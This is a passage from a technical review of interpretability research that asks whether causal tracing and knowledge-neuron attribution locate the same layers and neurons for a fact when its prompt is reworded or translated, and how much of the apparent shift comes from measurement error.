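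Questions raise another problem for any trace that scores the next token. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compared questions with sentences to be continued, using linear probes, which are simple models that predict a property from a hidden state. In the later layers, the probes recovered a factual attribute less well from questions, and the gap grew with depth. This is probably because an answer to a question often starts with a filler word such as "The", which the final state must first encode. The worked examples in the current-year prompts avoid this problem, but a trace of an ordinary question might not.

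### The year and the tense of a verb

Van Adrichem and colleagues compare the declarative task with an associative one, in which the model completes "In [year] there" with a verb. The verb should be "was" after "In 1960 there", and "will" or "is" after a future year. The year corresponds to the subject of a fact, and the tense to the object. Across 70 prompts, half with past years and half with future years, zeroing modules had the largest effects in the early layers at the year's tokens and in the later layers at the final token. This closely resembles the pattern for ordinary facts.

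In a separate experiment, Van Adrichem and colleagues searched the hidden states for a single direction that controls the tense. They replaced the value along that direction with its value from a prompt about another year and checked whether the verb changed to match. They found such a direction at the year's last token in layers 4 through 22.

Van Adrichem and colleagues describe the associative mechanism as comparatively consistent and the declarative one as lacking a stable pathway. But they traced the declarative task under four wordings and the associative task under only one, changing just the year, which corresponds to tracing many subjects under one wording. They also ran the associative task with six other templates and with twelve more that put the verb before the year. The year at which the model switched tense stayed consistent, but this is a result about the model's output, and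 they did not trace those templates.

The closest thing to an associative trace on a reworded prompt is a test with the prompt in capital letters, "IN [year] THERE". The direction learned from the normal prompts also worked on this version, but less well. Swapping it gave the expected tense in 74% of cases at layer 4, 51% at layer 16 and 39% at layer 22. A random direction gave 14% on the normal prompts. Part of what the model computes at the year's tokens therefore carries over to the capitalized prompt, especially in the lower layers. This is a mild test of rewording because capital letters change the tokens but not the grammar.

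In the smaller OLMo2-1B, an edit at one layer changed the answer to many wordings, although the larger model in the same family showed no common site for four wordings. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ROME at layer 10 to change the year in "The current year is", with random text in front. They then asked for the year with ten differently worded instructions. The model's average answer matched the target for all eight target years, although for two of them some instructions produced no year. The edit left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. When they instead edited the link between years and tenses, the associative year moved to within six years of each target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

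The study is limited as evidence about paraphrases because "What is the current year?" does not name a subject, so it has no last subject token, where the early peak usually appears. The declarative traces may be unstable because the fact has no subject, and it would be rash to assume that traces for "The Eiffel Tower is in" would be unstable too.

### The same facts in several languages

Translation is an extreme form of rewording because it can change every token in the prompt, including the subject's name. If causal tracing finds the same layers after translation, it should find the same or nearby layers after an ordinary paraphrase.

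Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, traced facts about capital cities in four models of 27 billion to 141 billion parameters: Gemma-2-27B, Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. They translated prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" into German, Dutch and French, and averaged the traces for each language. In all four models, the averages peaked in similar layers across languages. Effects were strong at the subject in the middle layers and again later, when the model seems to retrieve the answer.

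Schut and colleagues also tested whether hidden states from different languages are compatible. They mixed the hidden state from a prompt in one language with the state from its translation, in varying proportions, and let the model continue from the mixture. For most models, accuracy stayed between the accuracies for the two languages. If the languages used unrelated representations of the same fact, an equal mixture should have produced nonsense much more often.

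These translations are less extreme rewordings than they may seem. "The capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent, "de hoofdstad van Canada", put the relation and the subject in the same order, and English, Dutch and French all spell "Canada" the same way. The last subject token may therefore be identical, even though the words before it differ.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) provides a harder test, covering up to eleven languages, including Russian, Arabic, Korean and Turkish. It traces XGLM and EuroLLM, which produce text from left to right, and mT5, which has a separate encoder for reading the prompt. It uses only facts that the model completed correctly. For EuroLLM, these ranged from 2,332 in English to 308 in Korean, excluding three languages with too few. Modules were restored in windows of 12% of the layers.

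EuroLLM and mT5 both had the early MLP site at the last subject token, in the lower layers of EuroLLM and across the whole encoder of mT5. XGLM did not have it, even in English. Within each model, the pattern was highly consistent across languages. The late site before the final layers also kept its position, though where it ended varied slightly in EuroLLM. In this sample, the pattern differed much more between models than between prompt languages.

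Besides tracing, Fierro and colleagues moved the state at the last token from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. For example, if the state from "France's capital is" is moved into "La capital de Alemania es" at certain layers, the model often answers "Berlin" in its English spelling. The moved state supplies the relation and the output language, while the Spanish prompt supplies the country. A subject state computed from Spanish text can thus work with a final state computed from English text, which is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than two similar average traces.

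Neither study compares the layers traced for the same fact in two languages, so opposite shifts for different facts could cancel out in the averages. The selection of prompts also favours agreement, because Fierro and colleagues could use only templates that end with the object for XGLM and EuroLLM. This excludes some of the word orders most likely to disturb the trace.

They report effects on the logit, the score that the model assigns to the answer before turning scores into probabilities. When they used probabilities, attention at the last subject token of EuroLLM looked more important than the MLPs at the final token, which they judged to be an exaggeration. Two studies of the same wording could therefore differ on the main site just because one reports probabilities and the other logits.

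### Paraphrase sets that could support a larger test

Fierro and colleagues took their prompts from mParaRel, a multilingual version of ParaRel with several templates for each relation. These prompts could be used to compare traces of the same fact across wordings. But when a model answered correctly under more than one template, they traced only one, chosen at random.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, kept the different wordings. They built datasets of ParaRel prompts for three models and sorted the predictions into those that seem to come from memory, those that are guesses, and those that rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. The table shows how many prompts and facts they classed as exact recall.

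| Model | Prompts | Facts | Average prompts per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,322 | 191 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,481 | 580 | 9.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,995 | 601 | 10.0 |

These prompts suit the question because their templates begin with the subject, so any shift in the trace beyond noise would have to come from the words after it. But Saynova and colleagues wanted to compare kinds of prediction, so they averaged the traces within each kind and did not compare the wordings of a single fact.

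Their averages confirmed that the middle MLP layers are important for exact recall, but for guesses and rules of thumb, the late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt were critical. The wording partly determines which kind of prediction the model makes. For example, "was born in" can favour London for almost any name, while another phrase for the same relation may not. If a paraphrase leads the model to rely on such a cue, the trace's peak could move from the subject to the end of the prompt, even though the answer stays the same.

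This may affect many standard tracing prompts. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that earlier work used for GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 probably depend on rules of thumb, and that 365 concern facts too obscure for the model to have memorized. Their exact-recall set probably understates how much wording matters, though, because a prediction counted as confident only if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. This excludes facts that the model knows under only one or two wordings.

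A larger test would also need to measure how much two traces differ when the wording stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes such a baseline, though for a different task. It identifies the connections between components that matter most when models rate text on a scale, then repeats the search with reworded instructions. It measures the overlap between the two sets as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

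For Qwen2.5-7B on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top 200 connections for the original and reworded versions overlapped by 74.9%. Two halves of the data with the original wording overlapped by only 65% to 70%, and random sets by less than 5%. The rewording therefore changed the result about as much as a new sample of examples did, so the 74.9% overlap doesn't show that the rewording replaced a quarter of the mechanism. Benz and colleagues report no such baseline for their six prompts, so the four-layer difference between two wordings of the Space Needle fact can't be compared with the variation that occurs without rewording.

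## How much of the movement is measurement error

Many trace curves have a nearly flat top, so small errors in the measured effects can move the traced layer by several layers, even if the model processes both prompts the same way.

### One prompt, five possible layers

In this invented example, a prompt has large indirect effects only at layers 14 to 18. The measured effect at each layer differs from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.005. The last column shows how often each layer would have the highest measured effect if the errors were independent and normally distributed.

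| Layer | True effect | Share of runs in which it is highest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.080 | 8% |
| 15 | 0.084 | 28% |
| 16 | 0.085 | 36% |
| 17 | 0.083 | 21% |
| 18 | 0.079 | 6% |

Two traces of this one prompt would give different layers 73% of the time, and layers at least two apart 30% of the time. The average distance would be 1.1 layers. More runs reduce this error only slowly. The true effects at layers 15 and 16 differ by 0.001, and an experimenter would need about 200 runs to make that difference twice its standard error.

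The example exaggerates how much the peak moves. In a real trace, all restorations that use the same noise draw start from the same corrupted run, so part of the error raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the peak. But the rest of the error can still move a broad peak, and broad peaks are common, as Hase and colleagues showed with their GPT-J traces. Error in the traced layer also weakens any correlation between that layer and something else, such as how well an edit there works.

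Between Lu and colleagues' two Mixtral samples, the layer with the largest effect changed from 19 to 21. On the second sample, restoring layer 21 recovered 0.496 of the logit difference (the gap between the scores of the true and the false answer), and restoring layer 19 recovered 0.457, with a 95% interval of 0.331 to 0.579. That interval includes the estimate for layer 21. Lu and colleagues sensibly treat layer 19 as part of a broader band, not as a unique site.

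### Noise draws and noise strength

Each noise draw gives a different corrupted run and so a slightly different trace. Meng and colleagues averaged over ten draws per prompt, while Lu and colleagues used one. Fixing the random seed makes a trace reproducible, but every rerun then repeats the same error, so measuring the size of the error requires new draws.

Rounding is another source of error. Large models often run in number formats that keep few digits, so the same calculation can give slightly different results when the computer groups prompts into different batches. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, checked this in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters by repeating 30 interventions per question with another batch size. The largest discrepancy in each model was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits. If two layers of a trace differ by less than that,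 the difference may be rounding error.

The kind of corruption matters more than either. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the usual Gaussian noise with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They built 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers, and restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. The average curve had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replaced subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced subjects.

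Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces, which could break mechanisms unrelated to the missing information. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and a different task, completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the name gave it 58% of their attention. After noise was added to one of the name tokens, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Replacing that token switched which name they attended to. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the noise peak for facts is an artefact, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it is. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement even gave sharper peaks than noise.

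Each kind of corruption has drawbacks for comparing wordings. Replacement involves no random draws, but the result may depend on which subject the experimenter substitutes, and its flatter curve makes the highest layer harder to identify. Noise gives a taller peak, but its strength is arbitrary and can affect the result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the set of important connections changed with it. The results were most erratic at around 0.2. The same setting can also produce different effective noise strengths for names of different lengths.

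### The restoration window

Zhang and Nanda also tested how much of the MLP peak comes from restoring several layers together. They restored each MLP layer alone, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers jointly. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

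Zhang and Nanda offer two explanations. Restoring several layers at once may block corrupted information from re-entering between them, or the layers may together complete a step that none can complete alone. Either way, they recommend trying single layers first.

Wide windows overlap, which flattens the top of the curve and makes the traced layer less certain, so it may shift between wordings through measurement error alone. The same smoothing also makes any two curves look alike, so a high correlation between the curves for two wordings is weak evidence that the model uses the same layers for both.

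The peak can also shift for a reason unrelated to the fact being traced. In GPT-2 models, the first MLP layer strongly affects the output whatever the task, so Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects they measured in the first three layers. A program that picks the layer with the largest effect may pick one of these three for some wordings.

### Probability or logit difference

Causal tracing usually measures the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, mainly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already brought the probability close to zero, restoring such a component can't lower it much further. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives practical advice, with the choice of metric and its pitfalls as a main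 theme.

Probability and logit difference can pick different layers in the same run because the probability of an answer depends on tens of thousands of tokens, while its logit difference depends on only two. For example, restoring layer 14 might raise "Seattle" the most relative to "Paris", while restoring layer 17 might raise the probability of "Seattle" the most because it also lowers many other cities. If the model could choose between only two tokens, both metrics would pick the same layer in any single run. Averaging over noise draws can also separate them, because a given change in logits changes the probability more in draws where the answer is neither almost certain nor almost excluded.

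The height of a peak depends on the metric even when only two tokens are possible. Raising the logit difference from −2 to 0 increases the probability from 12% to 50%, but raising the difference from 2 to 4 increases the probability only from 88% to 98%. A wording that hints at the answer can therefore have a much lower peak in probability even though restoring the state has the same effect on the logits.

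Dividing by the total effect partly corrects for this and leaves each prompt's traced layer unchanged. But it can distort averages over prompts, because dividing by a total effect close to zero turns a tiny error into a huge ratio. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how models weigh claims by analysts, averages over ten noise draws and still has to clip its curves at the 5th and 95th percentiles for this reason. Dropping prompts with a very small total effect before tracing is a cleaner solution, if the study reports how many it dropped.

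### The last subject token or the maximum over tokens

The metric also affects which token seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided that sum by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had more total effect than the last subject token. The emphasis on that last token therefore comes partly from measuring probability, and someone who reads the curve only there may miss much of the effect.

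Taking the maximum effect over tokens at each layer adds a bias that depends on prompt length. The largest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, and the bias grows with the number of measurements. If no token mattered at some layer, the maximum would average 1.27 standard deviations of the error above zero for six tokens and 1.63 for twelve. A longer paraphrase would therefore raise the curve of effect by layer without any change in the model.

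Restoring the last layer's state at the last token always brings back the full clean answer. A curve of hidden-state effects that takes the maximum over all tokens must therefore reach the total effect in the final layer, whatever the fact or the wording. Taking the maximum over only the subject's tokens avoids this problem.

### Single facts that don't follow the average

All these choices matter more when a fact's trace has more than one peak. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL using Meng and colleagues' settings. They report that many traces of single facts do not show the usual division between MLPs at the early site (the subject) and attention at the late site (the end of the prompt). For example, they point to one of the original published traces, where the MLPs had strong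 effects at both sites.

In Niu and colleagues' reproduction, the average over many facts still showed the division, but it also showed a weaker but visible MLP effect at the late site. They take this as evidence that the single trace was not a negligible anomaly. They don't count how many facts depart from the pattern, so their result shows that exceptions exist and somewhat affect the average, but not how common they are.

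They also traced subject-verb agreement, where the MLPs had their strongest effect at layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak at about layer 25. This reverses the order found for facts. If the answer to a paraphrase depends more on grammar and common phrasing, the factual trace could conceivably shift the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The traced layer is unstable when two peaks have similar heights. Suppose, in another invented example, that the MLP effect is 0.085 at layer 16 of the last subject token and 0.083 at layer 34 of the final token. With an error of 0.005 on each, the later peak would measure higher in about 39% of runs. If the traced layer is the maximum over all tokens, it would jump by 18 layers in those runs. Using only the last subject token would prevent the jump, but it would also miss the second peak, which is a real feature of how the model handles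 that prompt.

### What circuit studies suggest about the size of the error

Research on circuits provides a rough comparison. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. The studies below cover subject-verb agreement, the sentences about John and Mary, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. None of these tasks is factual recall, so the results indicate only what kind of variation to expect.

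Méloux and colleagues first measured the effect of each connection exactly, prompt by prompt, for two of the tasks in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Because the calculation is exact for a given prompt and corruption, this variation reflects differences in the connection's importance between prompts for the same task. With the fast gradient-based approximations that most circuit studies use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Causal tracing avoids the approximation error by performing each restoration in full, but it is still subject to the variation between prompts.

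They then searched for whole circuits with an approximate method, repeating the search on 100 datasets resampled from the original examples (bootstrapping) and on paraphrased prompts. The overlap between two circuits (shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either) averaged 0.561 under resampling and 0.799 under paraphrase.

These averages cover different sets of models and tasks because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task. The gap is wider for the five model-task combinations that they tested both ways.

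| Model | Task | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Years | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Years | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Names | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Names | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small | Names | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Average | | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The resampled and paraphrased conditions may differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that rewording matters less than the choice of examples. For Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, the circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 16% for those from paraphrased data. Unreliable circuits are likely to overlap less whatever the cause. As with the reworded rating instructions, low overlap alone doesn't show that the wording caused the difference.

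Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They took 1,000 prompts for one task in several templates, found a separate circuit for each prompt, and compared the circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues report that circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M, and argue that no single circuit explains how a model performs a task.

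Both results can be true because Méloux and colleagues average the scores over a dataset before choosing connections, while Wu and colleagues choose them for each prompt. If one template uses connections 1 to 10 and another uses 11 to 20, two datasets that each contain both templates in equal parts would yield the same 20 connections and an overlap of 1, even though single prompts from the two templates have an overlap of 0. The size of the rewording may matter too, since a paraphrase would change few of the chosen connections if it stayed within one of the groups Wu and colleagues found, but almost all of them if it crossed into the other group.

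Some of the variation under resampling also comes from the scoring method. Wu and colleagues developed a new method and applied it to four samples of 1,000 examples each. The circuits it found in different samples overlapped at least as much as those found by the standard method, and often more. Better measurement can reduce the differences between samples, but it would not remove a real difference between templates.

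With causal tracing, too, we need to trace individual facts repeatedly to tell whether shifts like those Benz and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL reflect a different mechanism or a noisy measurement.

### A sound test of stability

A test should start from facts for which the model gives the right answer under several wordings, since a wrong answer leaves no recall to trace. This filter can exclude many facts. Even with one wording per fact, Lu and colleagues went through 390 CounterFact records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral to find 256 usable ones for each. Requiring several correct wordings would exclude more, and the remaining facts would be the ones the model recalls most reliably. The study should therefore report how many facts and paraphrases it dropped. Paraphrases that change only the words after the subject are the most informative, because they leave the subject's hidden states in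 the clean run identical.

The noise should also be the same for every wording, but using the same random seed may not ensure this. If one prompt is longer, or the program processes the prompts in another order, the same seed can assign different noise to the subject. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulation models, where a shared seed can increase the variance of a comparison if the draws are mismatched. Saving a noise vector for each subject token and reusing it under every wording avoids this in tracing. The whole set of traces then needs repeating with several new sets of noise vectors.

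The comparison should cover whole curves as well as peaks. Two runs of the invented five-layer prompt may peak at layers 15 and 17 even though their curves are almost the same. Two curves may also share a peak at layer 16 when only one of them has a second hump at layer 34. The correlation between curves measures how similar their shapes are, and the area between them, divided by the total effect, measures how much their heights differ. It is best to choose one window, metric and token rule in advance, then check whether changing each one changes the answer.

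None of these measures means much without two baselines. Reruns of the same prompt with fresh noise show how much curves differ when nothing has changed. Traces of different facts in the same wording show how much they differ when the fact has changed. If $D$ is the average distance between two traces, a simple score places the paraphrases between these extremes:

$$S = \frac{D_{\mathrm{facts}} - D_{\mathrm{wordings}}}{D_{\mathrm{facts}} - D_{\mathrm{reruns}}}$$

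The score $S$ is 1 if traced layers differ no more between paraphrases than between reruns, and 0 if they differ as much as between unrelated facts. For example, if the average difference is 1.1 layers between reruns, 1.6 between paraphrases and 4.1 between unrelated facts, then $S$ is (4.1 − 1.6) / (4.1 − 1.1), or 0.83.

An experiment by Yavuz shows why the baseline of different facts is necessary. Yavuz identified 12 MLP units in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Their effects were almost perfectly stable under rephrasing, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. But replacing the units' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The units supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, so their stability gave no information about any particular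 fact. A traced layer could be stable for the same reason. If every fact traces to layer 16, all paraphrases will too, and $D_{\mathrm{facts}}$ will be hardly larger than $D_{\mathrm{reruns}}$.

With several facts, wordings and repeats, the test can also separate the sources of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning agents, separating differences between training runs and between test maps from the noise of repeated evaluation. Applied to the facts and templates of one relation, with $R$ repeated traces for each pair, the same method gives

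$$\hat\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}} = \mathrm{MS}_E, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\mathrm{fact}\times\mathrm{wording}} = \frac{\mathrm{MS}_{FW} - \mathrm{MS}_E}{R}$$

Here $\mathrm{MS}_E$ is the variance between repeats of the same prompt (about 1.0 for the traced layer in the invented five-layer example). $\mathrm{MS}_{FW}$ is the variation that remains between prompts after subtracting the average for each fact and each wording, scaled so that noise alone would make it equal to $\mathrm{MS}_E$. A positive difference means that rewording shifts the traced layer by different amounts for different facts. A shift that is the same for all facts appears in a separate term and would be much less of a problem, since researchers could correct for it.

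Finally, the intervals should reflect variation between facts, because paraphrases of the same fact are not independent evidence, and neither are repeated noise draws. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) averages over repeated interventions first, then resamples the prompts to obtain intervals, and reports the variation between random draws separately. A paraphrase test could similarly resample facts, keeping each fact's wordings and repeats together. Because facts of the same relation share templates, it should also check the result after averaging within relations, as Lu and colleagues did. If the study uses its own data to choose which layers to compare, it has to repeat that choice in every resample, or the intervals will be too narrow.

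Such a test is feasible. Saynova and colleagues collected 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL. Tracing all 48 layers at the last subject token with ten noise draws would require about 635,000 restored runs on these short prompts, and doing this five times would require about 3.2 million.

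## Whether paraphrases point to the same neurons

Causal tracing can find the same layer for two wordings of a fact even when the model relies on different knowledge neurons for each. Knowledge neurons are the individual MLP units that attribution methods mark as responsible for the answer.

### How attribution selects knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term. They worked with BERT-base, which fills in masked words and has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a masked word. For each neuron, they raised the activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer. This method is called integrated gradients. Let $\bar w$ be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P(w)$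 the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets the activation to $w$. The attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The score is therefore the probability that the answer would lose if this neuron alone were set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the neuron scores 0.15. (Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.)

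Causal tracing measures how much restoring one clean state repairs a damaged run, while attribution measures how much one neuron contributes to an intact run. The two methods also usually look at different tokens. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the masked word, where BERT predicts the answer, and found most knowledge neurons in the topmost layers. The early peak in causal tracing is at the last subject token, in the middle layers. Niu and colleagues note that the two methods place facts at different depths. Evidence about knowledge neurons may therefore concern the end of recall more than the middle-layer site for which causal tracing is known.

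### A selection rule that guarantees agreement

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They expected some of these to respond to grammar or particular words, not to the fact. Paraphrases should share the factual neurons but not the others, so the researchers kept only neurons that recurred across a set share of a fact's prompts. They started this cutoff at 70% and moved it in steps of five percentage points until the relation averaged two to five neurons per fact. With nine prompts, which is typical of ParaRel, a neuron must appear for at least seven of them at a 70% cutoff, but for only five at 50%.

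This procedure left 4.13 neurons per fact. Their agreement across paraphrases isn't evidence of stability, because Dai and colleagues discarded the neurons that didn't agree. The adjustments to the cutoff are more informative. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search on BERT, the final cutoffs for six ParaRel relations ranged from about 52% to 81%. At the starting cutoff, one relation averaged more than ten neurons per fact, while another averaged only 0.2, so at least about four in five of its facts had no neuron that recurred in enough paraphrases to meet the cutoff.

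Dai and colleagues also tested their neurons on wordings that weren't used to select them. They collected web texts about the same facts and masked the object. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 in texts that named both subject and object, but 0.019 in texts chosen only for naming the subject. Activation was higher when a text expressed the relation more directly. For example, the neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but 1.27 on one calling it perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland. This is some evidence that a few neurons respond to a fact even when it is reworded, as long as the new wording states the relation plainly.

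The neurons were also fairly specific to individual facts. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

Niu and colleagues found that the search for knowledge neurons also identifies neurons linked to grammar. In BERT, it returned the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". Paraphrases often differ in grammar, so two wordings could have different high-scoring neurons even if the neurons for the fact were the same.

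### The consistency score

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, skipped the selection across paraphrases and compared the neurons found for each prompt separately. They used 27,610 ParaRel facts and the models GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. To avoid depending on a single method, they ran the original integrated gradients and two variants with different starting points. One variant replaces a single word at a time with a padding token, and the other starts from a sentence of end-of-text tokens.

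Let $N_1, \dots, N_k$ be the sets of neurons found for the $k$ wordings of a fact. The consistency score has a strict and a relaxed form:

$$\mathrm{CS}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \frac{|N_1 \cap \dots \cap N_k|}{|N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_k|}, \qquad \mathrm{CS} = \frac{|\{n : n \text{ is in at least two sets}\}|}{|N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_k|}$$

Suppose three wordings give the sets {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {c, e, f}. Together they contain six neurons. Only c is in all three, so the strict score is 1/6. Both b and c are in at least two, so the relaxed score is 2/6. Chen and colleagues use the relaxed form, in which a neuron can still count if the method misses it under some wordings.

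They classed a fact as inconsistent if its relaxed score was below 0.1. The table shows the share of such facts.

| Model | Original method | Padding variant | End-of-text variant | Inconsistent by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 61% | 60% | 55% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 84% | 85% | 82% | 77% |

The overlap is low in absolute terms. Inconsistent facts scored 0.03 to 0.04 on average, and consistent ones scored only 0.16 to 0.25, less than the three invented sets above. The three methods agree, so a quirk of one is unlikely to explain the result. But all three are forms of integrated gradients and may share weaknesses.

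### Erasing the neurons of one wording

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the neurons matter by setting their MLP weights to zero to erase a fact. They used the neurons of one prompt, those of all its paraphrases combined, or a selection that favored neurons whose scores across the paraphrases were high on average and varied little. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8b. The last column is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

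| Facts | Neurons erased | Answer lost on the original prompt | Answer lost on paraphrases | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One prompt's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One prompt's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | All prompts' | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | All prompts' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
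| Inconsistent | Best across paraphrases | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

The second row is the study's strongest evidence that different wordings of a fact can depend on different neurons. When the original prompt's neurons were erased for inconsistent facts, that prompt lost its answer in 34% of cases, while the paraphrases lost theirs in only 4%. If every wording used the same neurons and the sets differed only because attribution is imprecise, the damage should have been about equal, as it was for consistent facts. Even so, the original prompt kept its answer about two thirds of the time, so most of what produces the answer lies outside the erased neurons.

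The 105% rise in perplexity is harder to interpret because sets that barely overlap have a much larger union, and erasing more neurons does more damage whatever their role. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the damage comes from the number erased alone.

The last row complicates the claim that paraphrases of an inconsistent fact have no neurons in common. When Chen and colleagues chose neurons by their scores across all paraphrases, erasing them carried over to paraphrases at a rate of 0.30, the same as for consistent facts, with little damage elsewhere. Many inconsistent facts therefore seem to have neurons that matter under several wordings, but searching one prompt at a time and applying a cutoff can miss them.

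### Do neurons belong to queries?

Chen and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons are tied to the particular wording of the query rather than to the fact. They call this query localization. On this account, a fact has several groups of neurons, and attention selects the group that suits the wording.

To test the first part of the proposal, they changed the activation of different sets of neurons and measured the effect on the answer. For inconsistent facts, a prompt's own neurons had a much larger effect than those of its paraphrases. Neurons common to all the paraphrases had an especially small effect, but this adds little because a low consistency score already implies that there are few or no such neurons.

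For the second part, Chen and colleagues looked for tokens that received unusually high attention from a given head, and reduced the attention to them. This lowered the activation of the prompt's own neurons and the probability of the right answer. The activation of other wordings' neurons and of randomly chosen neurons changed little. Increasing the attention affected the answer much less than reducing it. They attribute this to attention having already selected the right neurons.

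These results show that which neurons are active depends on the information attention brings in. That would also be true without any selection, because an MLP layer at the end of a prompt receives information about the subject only through attention. A more direct test would be to transfer the attention pattern from one wording to another and check whether the active neurons change.

### What the 77% depends on

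The share of inconsistent facts depends on the cutoff. Besides a fixed cutoff of 0.1, Chen and colleagues used Otsu's method, which finds the cutoff that best separates the scores into two groups. For LLaMA2-7b this cutoff was 0.17, and the share of facts that all three methods class as inconsistent rose from 55% to 70%. For LLaMA3-8b it was 0.08, and the share fell from 77% to 70%, which removed the apparent difference between the two models. Chen and colleagues also varied the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.80 and found some inconsistent facts at every value, but this only requires that some facts score below 0.04.

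They report that the two groups differ very significantly, with t-statistics between 105 and 236. This test can't show that there are two kinds of fact, because they formed the groups by splitting the facts on the same score they then compared. Splitting 27,610 scores from a single bell curve at the mean would also give a t-statistic of about 220.

The score also depends on the number of wordings. In an invented example, attribution finds ten neurons for every prompt. Two are always the same, and the other eight never recur.

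| Wordings | Neurons in at least two sets | Neurons in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2 | 26 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 2 | 74 | 0.03 |

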